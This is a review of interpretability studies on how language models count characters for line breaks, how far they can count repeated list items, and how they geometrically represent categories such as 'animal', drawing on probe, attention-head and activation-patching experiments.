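At each line break, the model also represents, on a separate curve, the width of the line that just ended. It then has to compare this width with the current count, which an attention head can do because it sets its weights by comparing vectors. The head transforms the vector at the current position and the vector at an earlier position, and gives the earlier position more weight if the results point in similar directions.

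Before any attention head transforms them, the vectors for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which raises the maximum similarity to about 1. These heads give the line break a large weight when the current line is nearly as long as the previous one. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

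A single circle shows why one rotation is enough for every width. Suppose that a count of i is at the angle 2πi/T and a width of k is at 2πk/T, where T is the number of characters in a full turn. Rotating the count forward by s characters gives a similarity of

cos( 2π(k − i − s) / T )

which is greatest when k − i = s. With s = 8, the head responds most strongly to 42 characters in a line of 50, and equally strongly to 92 in a line of 100. Only the difference matters. If the model stored both quantities on a straight line, multiplying them would give a result that simply grows with both and has no peak where they are close. The real curve has more than two dimensions and stretches at higher counts, so the match to a circle is only approximate.

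A single boundary head can't precisely determine how many characters are left in the line. The output of one of them is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several, usually in sets of about three, each with a different offset. For example, one head's output changes most when 10 to 20 characters are left, and another's when 5 to 15 are left. The sum of their outputs forms a curve, mostly in two dimensions, on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

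### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, the model has estimated how many characters remain in the line and predicted the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a change in one hardly affects the representation of the other. A single flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it is too long.

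The researchers tested this boundary on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen line end above a randomly chosen position within a line 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model cannot always know the next word, and others come from reducing the representation to three dimensions.

Sparse features show the same decision on individual passages. In the "aluminum" passage, the most influential feature becomes active when the next word would overrun the line, making a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features suppress a line break when the next word only just fits.

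The model seems to base its line breaks mainly on the most likely next word. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word too long for the line and transfer it to the line break. The researchers compared the model's predictions with those for the same text without line breaks, and the differences did not match this method. They did not study how the model processes words made of several tokens, or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

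### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the curve's main directions from the activations in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the correct next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" passage. If μ₄₂ is the average activation vector for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for another count c, the new activation is

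a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers substituted a different character count at the last word, "called", in three neighbouring early layers, and changed the word before it to match. The model's tendency to break the line changed with the substituted count, even when they substituted only the six main directions. Later in the network, substituting the number of characters *remaining* also changed the prediction.

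These swaps resemble those in the small matching networks, but the test was narrower because the researchers varied the count in only one passage and observed one prediction.

The researchers also disturbed the count by editing the text itself. Some of the heads that normally look back from one line break to the previous one also give weight to "@@", which marks a place where a count might sensibly restart in a git diff, a format programmers use to list changes to files. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line, the heads shifted some of their weight to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

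The team inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places, and most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. A few, including "@@" and ">>", lowered it a lot, and most of those are used in code or as separators. Pairs that the counting heads weighted more heavily also tended to lower the probability more. The team had predicted the effect of "@@" from the behaviour of the heads, so the result is good evidence for their account, although the moderate effect of most other pairs suggests that any odd insertion interferes somewhat.

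### An approximate count and a general comparison

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the exact character count, from 1 to 150, using activations after the first two layers. Its root mean square error was five characters, which is large when a word such as "aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one. The model's own estimate may be better, since the classifier may read the activations imperfectly and the representation becomes sharper in the next few layers. But the model clearly doesn't represent the count as a discrete item such as the numeral "42".

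The comparison is much more rule-like. A boundary head applies the same rotation to every count, so it works for any width the model can represent, without separate rules for lines of 50 and 100 characters. It also works when lines are separated by something other than a single line break, such as a double line break or a vertical bar. A fixed operation on a graded quantity therefore does much of what rules do with symbols, at least over the widths that occur in ordinary text.

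### Two descriptions of the same count

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The model's count can be described by the strengths of the features or by a position on the curve, and either description can be used to reconstruct the other well. A boundary head can also be described in two ways, as connecting many pairs of features or as performing one rotation.

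Describing the computation with features turns a single rotation into many connections, and the researchers call the extra effort needed to understand them a "complexity tax". Describing it as a curve is simpler, but someone can find the curve only by knowing which quantity to look for and sorting the activations by its value. This is straightforward for the number of characters in a line, but much harder for a concept that has no obvious scale.

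The team's experience illustrates the second problem. They first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They did not know to separate the current count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at line breaks. They identified the right quantities from the features. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks when the researchers read text that activated them, and the features' roles became clear only in the specially prepared passages.

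If the division into ten features were an accident of the method, a dictionary of another size should divide the curve differently. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the division seems fairly stable. It was not completely clean, however. Three features covered roughly the same range of counts, but one responded at all line widths, another mostly in wide lines, and the third mostly near the end of a line. (Sparse features do not always divide a curve so neatly.)

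### The curve in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters, tested how often models predicted the line breaks, then fitted linear probes to each layer. Ranges in the table cover several sizes of the same model family.

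| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for the count | Layer | Variation in three main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Size alone does not explain which models predict line breaks well. Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M, perhaps because GPT-2 saw less text with fixed line widths. The successful models generally had a smooth, ordered curve. T-Tech also found sparse features that peak at particular counts, such as about 62 in Llama. Automatically generated labels for these features often did not describe this role.

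Unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count in the open models is easiest to read in later layers, never in the first two, and three directions capture most of the variation instead of six. The smaller number of directions may come partly from the test, because Gurnee's averages combined lines of many widths, while T-Tech used only one width. In Gemma 3, a linear probe reads the count poorly even though the model breaks lines well.

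In the stronger models, the helix makes a full turn about every 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width. This does not show that the curve adjusts to the width, because the counts run only from 0 to 149 and any curve that turns about once over that range would give a similar figure. The researchers would have to repeat the measurement with other widths to find out whether it adjusts.

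T-Tech's results are correlations, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the curve in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 96.8% of the variation in three directions. Removing those directions made the model break lines in the wrong places much more often, while removing three random directions had little effect.

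They then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without correcting its line breaks. The original model's line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. Training on the shape of the helix reduced this error to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6. The difference between the two methods almost disappeared once the model had seen five or more lines.

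Two other results suggest that a cleaner helix does little by itself to improve the count. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix alone into the original model, its error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Ordinary training improved line breaking the most but hardly changed the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant directions before ordinary training and 73% after it, compared with 93% after training on the shape. The model needs these directions, but most of the improvement must have come from changes elsewhere.

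The comparison by rotation also appears outside Claude. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads responded at different distances from the end, much like the boundary heads. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the same heads compared the current position with the length of the earlier strings. Position and length again lay on curves that matched where the two were equal. Replacing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings made the model expect the next string to end sooner. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Claude study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

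The model's sentences were almost always the right length for targets below 11 words. Errors increased slowly for longer targets, and the median error was just under four words for a target of 24. This fits a graded count, although longer targets also give a model more chances to make errors.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B and got mixed results. A single direction captured more than 90% of the variation between averages for the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table. Indentation in code needed two or three directions, and the size of written numbers needed four or five, with no clear order. Heads that rearranged the indentation values while keeping them in order appeared in Qwen but were much weaker in Gemma.

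The single direction for bracket depth may mostly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them, rather than count the depth. In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths from 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. Bassi and Tomar also replaced the main directions for each quantity, but they measured only whether a probe could still read the value, not whether the model's predictions changed.

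## Language models counting the items in a list

A rough character count is often enough to decide where to break a line, because most words clearly fit or clearly don't. Counting the items in a list requires an exact answer, since 49 is wrong when there are 50. Several studies from 2026 tested how far language models can count exactly, and what their activations contain when they get the answer wrong.

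### How far models can count

The simplest test uses a string of identical items, such as "a, a, a". *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* gave such strings to 205 models and asked them to reply with the number of items as a whole number and nothing else. The models had no tools, so they could not count by running code. The researchers started with one item, added one at a time, and marked each answer right or wrong.

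They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which right answers stop being the majority. This is rarely the first wrong answer, because nearly every model makes an isolated slip and then gets longer strings right. The researchers therefore divide the record into two parts, with more than half of the answers right in the first part and fewer than half in the second, and choose the division that makes the whole record most probable. Suppose a model is right from 1 to 5, wrong at 6, right from 7 to 9, and wrong from 10 to 12. If the division comes after 9, eight of the nine earlier answers are right and all three later ones are wrong, so the probability of the record is

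(8/9)⁸ × (1/9) × 1³ ≈ 0.043

A division after 5 gives 1⁵ × (3/7)³ × (4/7)⁴ ≈ 0.008. The capacity is therefore 9, despite the slip at 6.

The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median has grown slowly, from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for those from 2026. The table gives results for some of the newest models, with a dash where the researchers tested only one setting.

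| Model | Capacity | Capacity with reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 226 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 36 | at least 96 |

Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but Opus 4.8 reached only 133. Repeating the test can change a model's result by 20% to 30%, so small differences mean little. The drop between these two models is much larger than that.

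The symbol that separates the items also affects how high a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. The separator would not affect a counter that only added one for each item.

Beyond their capacity, models tend to miss by a few items, miss by a round number, or guess a round number. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. It often made the same mistake when it had to answer in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so the error does not come from writing digits. When the researchers asked for only the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. Similarly, GPT-J's sums were often wrong by exactly ten. However, Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it may drop the hundred in that reasoning.

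### Reading the count in six open models

The researchers also looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes at four depths to the activations at the last position of the prompt, using only list lengths within each model's capacity. They then tested the probes on counts left out of the fitting. Every probe predicted the count with an R² of at least 0.94. Rounded to a whole number, the best probe for each model was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. Probes were exactly right most often in the early layers, and 20 to 50 percentage points less often in the last layer.

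A probe's errors seem to change gradually as the count rises, so a probe that slightly overestimates 30 items usually slightly overestimates 31 as well. At most depths the noise was more than half an item, too much for a model to count exactly from this signal alone.

The researchers then applied the same probes to strings just beyond each model's capacity. Within that capacity, the probes' reading rises by one for each added item. Beyond it, the reading in the earliest layer rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five of the models and hardly at all in the sixth. In the last layer, the reading fell in all six models as the string grew. The researchers conclude that a weakened signal of the count survives in the early layers, but later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

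Some of this decline may come from the probes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, 2026) fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about ten for all of them. But when they fitted probes to every length except one, the probes usually predicted the omitted length correctly, at least for lengths 11 to 14. If the counts lie along a curve, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe fitted to one part of the curve will give wrong counts for the next part.

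### Transplanting a count

To test whether the models use the signal, the researchers changed the activations at the last position along the probe's direction. The answer almost never changed, even when the edit should have raised or lowered the count by twenty. Copying the whole last-layer activation vector from another run transferred that run's answer. But the last layer already holds a number ready for output, and the same directions carry the answer when a model only copies a number from the prompt.

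Edits at the positions of the items worked better. In three of the six models, shifting the count at every item from the middle layers onwards moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. Beyond the model's capacity, the effect was at most 0.1.

In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items in one string with those of the last items in a donor string, from an early layer upwards, without changing the text. More items followed, whose activations were not replaced. If the original string had 20 items, the donor string had 30, and five more items followed, a model that relied on the donor's count would answer 35 instead of 25.

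| Model | Exact continuations from the donor's count |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 18 |

Transplants between strings with the same count changed nothing. These models can therefore carry a count forward in their activations and add to it, although the transplant failed about half the time. Because the transplants moved whole activation vectors, they do not show how the models represent the count. The same method also had some effect on a different task, in which Gemma had to track objects changing places. The last few positions may therefore hold a general summary of the task so far that includes the count.

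### Exact over a limited range

A rough magnitude would not produce such a sudden failure. Suppose a model held a magnitude whose noise grew in proportion to the count, as in the approximate number system, and rounded it to the nearest whole number. It would be right whenever the noise was less than half an item, so for n items and a Weber fraction w,

P(exact) = 2Φ( 0.5 / (w × n) ) − 1

If this probability is 50% at 50 items, it is 80% at 26 items and 20% at 133. The probability falls much faster for the models in the study, typically from 80% to 20% over about a tenth of their capacity. For Claude Fable 5, that drop came between 313 and 345 items.

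The count in these models is best described as exact over a limited range, even though the signals that researchers can read from the activations are graded. An exact register, such as a turnstile counter, is also a poor description, because it would count section signs without difficulty and its value would be equally easy to transplant every time.

Evidence from the six open models does not support the idea that language models get an exact count by combining several imprecise signals, as a rough size and short waves can together give the exact value of a written number. Probes could read a wave with a period of ten in the last layer, but rotating it to represent a different last digit changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the intended digit. The idea would fit Gemini's missing hundreds, because an error in one signal would shift the answer by a fixed amount.

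The limited range also depends on the items being identical. When the models had to count one kind of item among others, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts well within their capacities. The count of a string of identical items is simply its length, but in a mixed list the model must first pick out the members of one group, as people must before they can judge whether most of the dots are yellow.

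### The right count behind a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer while its activations still contain information about the right one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five small models on a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. With commas instead of spaces, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B also answered 10.

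In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe could read the number of apples from every layer after the input embedding, with an R² above 0.99. To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. The leading number was 12 through layer 14's attention, then changed to 8 after that layer's MLP block. Removing the block's output changed the answer, which confirms that the block contributes to the error.

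The leading number before the block was 12, and 10 was only one of the top five candidates in the last few layers, so this isn't evidence that the block hides a correct answer. Llama 3.2 3B is a better example of overwriting, because 10 led in layers 24 and 25 until an MLP block in layer 26 put 14 back in the lead.

The probe may also have detected the length of the prompt rather than a count, since the prompts differed only in how many times the word appeared. When Venkatesh replaced one apple with a banana, Qwen2.5 3B still answered 10, as it would if it relied on length.

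Counting letters in words avoids this problem, since a long word may contain only one "p". In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter appears in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The right answer was one, two or three equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Most Gemma and Qwen models answered 1 to nearly every question.

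Datta and colleagues trained probes on some words and tested them on others. They report that early and middle layers contain information about the letters. They also report that a few components near the end, mainly the MLP blocks of the last two layers, make the right answer less likely. To find these components, they ran pairs of prompts that differed in the word or the letter, and copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. A component suppresses the right answer if copying its activations from the run where that answer is correct makes that answer less likely. This is causal evidence about individual components, but a model might still answer wrongly without them.

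### Different models make different mistakes

Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether late layers spoil the count in the same way in every model, in which case one repair might work for all of them. They gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and sorted the mistakes into three main types: answering an odd length with a nearby even number, favouring a few mid-sized numbers, and answering too low. The third column of the table compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15.

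| Model | Typical mistake | Even minus odd (points) | Accuracy with common words | Accuracy with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | nearby even number | +40 | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | nearby even number | +39 | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | nearby even number | +36 | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | nearby even number | +24 | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | weaker preference for even numbers | +10 | 86% | 93% |
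| OLMo 2 32B | a few mid-sized numbers | +5 | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | too low | −24 | 43% | 54% |

Qwen2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven. The types do not simply follow model families, because the smaller Gemma 2 9B lacks the preference for even numbers. Splitting words into more tokens does not explain the mistakes. The longest lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens as those of common words, yet all seven models counted random strings more accurately, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart.

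When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe could still read the true length 85% to 96% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct these errors by reversing the output of one late MLP block and halving its strength. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B model, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In a broader test on Qwen2.5 32B, the edit fixed 84 answers but spoiled 182, which suggests that it does more than release a hidden correct answer.

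Part of the pattern exists before instruction training. With common words, the base version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 points higher on even lengths than on odd ones, and instruction training widened the gap to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues could not find what in the training caused the models to give certain wrong numbers more often than others. All seven models are older than those in the capacity table, so their failures at eleven items are weak evidence of how far current models can count.

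### Writing the items down

As a much simpler remedy for these errors, Ait Hou and colleagues made three of the models list the items before giving the total, and accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied why models count better when they write out their reasoning first, a method known as chain of thought. They scattered up to 20 short records, each with a city's score, through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many records there were. In the shortest passages, models that answered at once had a median accuracy of 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average across all the tests.

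A model that answers at once has to gather all the records in one step, so its attention heads spread their weight over most of them. If it writes a list instead, it can find one record at a time, with certain heads concentrating on the next record in the passage just before it writes each entry. Shan and colleagues tried to identify each record's position, from first to tenth, by comparing Qwen3 8B's activations with the average for each position. They identified the position correctly 46% of the time from activations at the records in the passage and 98% of the time from activations at the entries in the written list.

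Shan and colleagues then deleted activations after the model had written its list. Deleting those for the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen3 8B and 70% in Gemma 4 E4B, while deleting those for the written list reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. The final count therefore comes from the written list. Each entry is a separate item in the model's own text, and if the model numbers the entries, the running count becomes a discrete symbol that the model can read back.

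But numbering is not essential. In lists without numbers, Shan and colleagues replaced the activations for one record with those for the next. Both models then usually skipped a record and continued from the later place, Qwen in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the transplanted activations also contained the record's content, so the models may have been continuing from a particular city instead of from a number.

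A model can still miscount when it writes out its steps. If it has a 1% chance of missing each record, its chance of finding all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Dividing a list into parts could keep each partial count within the range where the model counts exactly. Shan and colleagues cite work by Hasani and colleagues (2026) on how models combine partial counts from lists that are already divided.

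Writing out their reasoning hardly helps models count identical items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to only 89 but could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to the next, so a tendency to give up on long tasks does not explain the limit. Every link in the chain contained a different word, which let the model find its place. In a list of identical items, a model that has written "40" beside an "a" cannot identify which "a" in the prompt it had reached.

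In 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the final number did not follow from the model's written reasoning. Some models copied out the string and counted the copy, which had diverged from the original or stopped at a round number. Another model abandoned its tally at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct.

None of these studies compares written lists with the role of number words in human counting. The closest is a remark in *A minimal probe* that a person with a pencil could count such a string without limit. A person can tell identical items apart by crossing off each "a", but these models could not mark the string they were given.

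## How language models represent categories

To count the vehicles in a mixed list, a model must first identify which items are vehicles. It could represent a category such as "vehicle" or "bird" in at least four ways. It might store a list of members, with robin, penguin and every other bird entered separately. It might place the vectors for bird words together in one region of the activation space. It might have a direction in that space along which bird words score high and all other words score low. Or it might have a condition, "is a bird", that it can apply to any item. A list is closest to a mathematical set, whereas a region or a direction allows for better and worse examples.

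### A vector for "animal"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes how a direction could represent a category in the last step of a language model. At that step, the model has one activation vector for the text so far and one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the text vector by the token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product, and a higher score means a higher probability. Adding a new vector to the text vector changes each token's score by the dot product of the token's vector and the new vector, whatever the text.

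The researchers define a category by its members. "Animal" corresponds to the set of animal words in the vocabulary, and "bird" is a subcategory if that set includes all the bird words. They then look for a vector that makes animal words more likely without changing anything else. If the vector also made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would represent something about dogs as well, so all animal words must have the same dot product with it. Likewise, all other words must share a single dot product with the vector, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin.

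In this ideal case, the animal vector works like the definition of a set, with the same value for every member and zero for everything else. It does not represent typicality, so "penguin" would be as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues expect a trained model's values to cluster around these two values rather than match them exactly.

They also give each category vector a length, equal to how far the category's members lie along the vector's direction. This lets us add and subtract categories. Suppose the vectors have three entries, with "animal" as (2, 0, 0), "bird" as (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" as (2, 0, 1). The table gives the dot products for four words that fit the theory.

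| Word | Word vector | With "animal" | With "bird" | With "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (2, 1, −4) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| dog | (2, −4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| trout | (2, −4, −4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the text vector raises the scores of "robin", "dog" and "trout" by 4. Each becomes about 55 times as likely relative to "oak", but "robin" and "dog" remain as likely as each other.

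Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), which represents what distinguishes birds from other animals. Making a text more about animals should not favour birds over other animals, so this difference should be at right angles to the animal vector. In the example it is, because their dot product is zero. The same is true of the difference between "bird" and "mammal", (0, 1, −1). In a real model, the right angles appear only after the researchers rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

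Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors for the values. If a model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the shape must be a simplex, which is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes "fish" more likely without changing the ratio of "mammal" to "bird". If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without also changing that ratio.

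### Tests on a dictionary of categories

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They chose 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google whose word vectors have 2,048 entries. They fitted a vector to 70% of the words in each category and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The unseen members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the unseen members scored close to 0. The model's vectors for words in the same category therefore have something in common, which would not be expected if a category were merely a list of words.

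Adding a category vector also mostly preserved other distinctions. Adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. The gap between mammal and reptile words changed by only 0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2. The relative probability of a particular mammal and a particular reptile could therefore easily change threefold, so category membership in the model is far from all-or-nothing. The calculation uses only the fixed word vectors from the last step, so it does not show how earlier layers represent animals.

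Related categories had similar vectors, as expected if the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" both contain the vector for "animal". In Gemma, the closer two categories were in WordNet, the more similar their vectors were. After shuffling, the vectors for sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" were no longer similar. Llama 3 8B gave much the same results.

### Would random vectors do the same?

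The predicted right angles also appeared, with the difference between a subcategory's vector and its parent's having a cosine similarity close to 0 with the parent's. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that randomness can produce similar results, and call the findings about right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

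Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle 95% of the time. The objection is right about polytopes. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four random points in such a space almost always form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues' definition also gives a polytope to {dog, sandwich, running}, which is not a natural category.

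High dimensions alone do not explain why the parent vector is at a right angle to the difference between child and parent, because the parent vector is itself part of that difference. If "bird" and "animal" were unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting "animal" from "bird" would leave a vector that points partly away from "animal", with a cosine of about −0.71. Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they paired categories with randomly chosen parents.

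Class inclusion explains the right angles better. Suppose six words have vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other. All six words belong to a parent category, three of them also belong to a subcategory, and each category is represented by the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the two averages is 1/6, and so is the dot product of the parent's average with itself. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent's average, although the words were arbitrary. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation, and their shuffled word vectors also produced the right angles.

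They then broke the inclusion by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The cosine stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This shows that meaning affects the result, which the test on unseen words had already shown. Real animal words resemble one another, so two samples of them give nearly the same vector, while shuffled words have nothing in common. The tests on unseen words and sibling categories are much better evidence that the model represents categories than the right angles are.

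*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy without requiring exact right angles. It traces the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another in text. "Robin" shares many of its neighbours with "sparrow", fewer with "dog" and fewer still with "granite". In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from such neighbours, the directions along which the vectors vary most separate broad categories, and directions with less variation separate narrower ones. The same pattern appears in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy follows from the statistics of text, and the model needs no rule about which categories include others.

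Park's method covers only single tokens, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that handles multi-token names and earlier layers. It writes the relation as Babe Ruth ⊂ baseball player, using the sign for inclusion. In set theory, however, Babe Ruth is a *member* of the class of baseball players, while the class of pitchers is included in it. A geometry that treats both relations as a step down the same hierarchy cannot show whether a model distinguishes membership from inclusion, which someone looking for set-theoretic representations would want to know.

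### Category boundaries without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether the vectors in more than 40 models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters reflect people's categories and typicality judgements. They digitised the ratings from three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, together covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

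Word vectors form regions that roughly match human categories, even in small models. Shani and colleagues tested this by sorting the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They used k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using the category names. They then measured the clusters' overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec did about as well as much larger models.

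The match with typicality was much weaker. For each item, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its vector and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlated the ranking of items by similarity with the ranking by human typicality ratings, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. In input embeddings, BERT reached 0.38, but most models designed to generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best were generally worse at matching typicality.

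Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure. Their measure may be too narrow to support that conclusion. The vector for the word "bird" reflects how people use the word, and people who write about robins often have no reason to mention that they are birds. In Park's framework, the vector for the category also differs from the vector for the word "bird". Models could represent typicality along some other direction, or in how far each word falls from its category's average, but neither team tested these possibilities.

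To compare how efficiently people and models group items, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping by

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that a group's name gives about which item is meant. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

log₂ N − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) / N

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which the researchers set to 1, is its weight in L. Suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Two groups, one with 0 and 1 and the other with 10 and 11, require 1 bit and have a distortion of 0.25, so L is 1.25. A single group requires no bits but has a distortion of 25.25, so L is 25.25. Four groups of one require 2 bits and have no distortion, so L is 2. Two groups are therefore best, because they give the lowest L.

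At every number of clusters, the models' own clusters had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning. But the comparison favours the models, because distortion is a distance between model vectors and k-means chooses its groups to keep these distances small. Categories from any other source would almost certainly do worse. The balance between distortion and complexity is also arbitrary, since doubling every vector would quadruple the distortion and leave the complexity unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence about human thought. L also did not predict how well models performed on a standard test of knowledge.

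### Finding the fruit in a list

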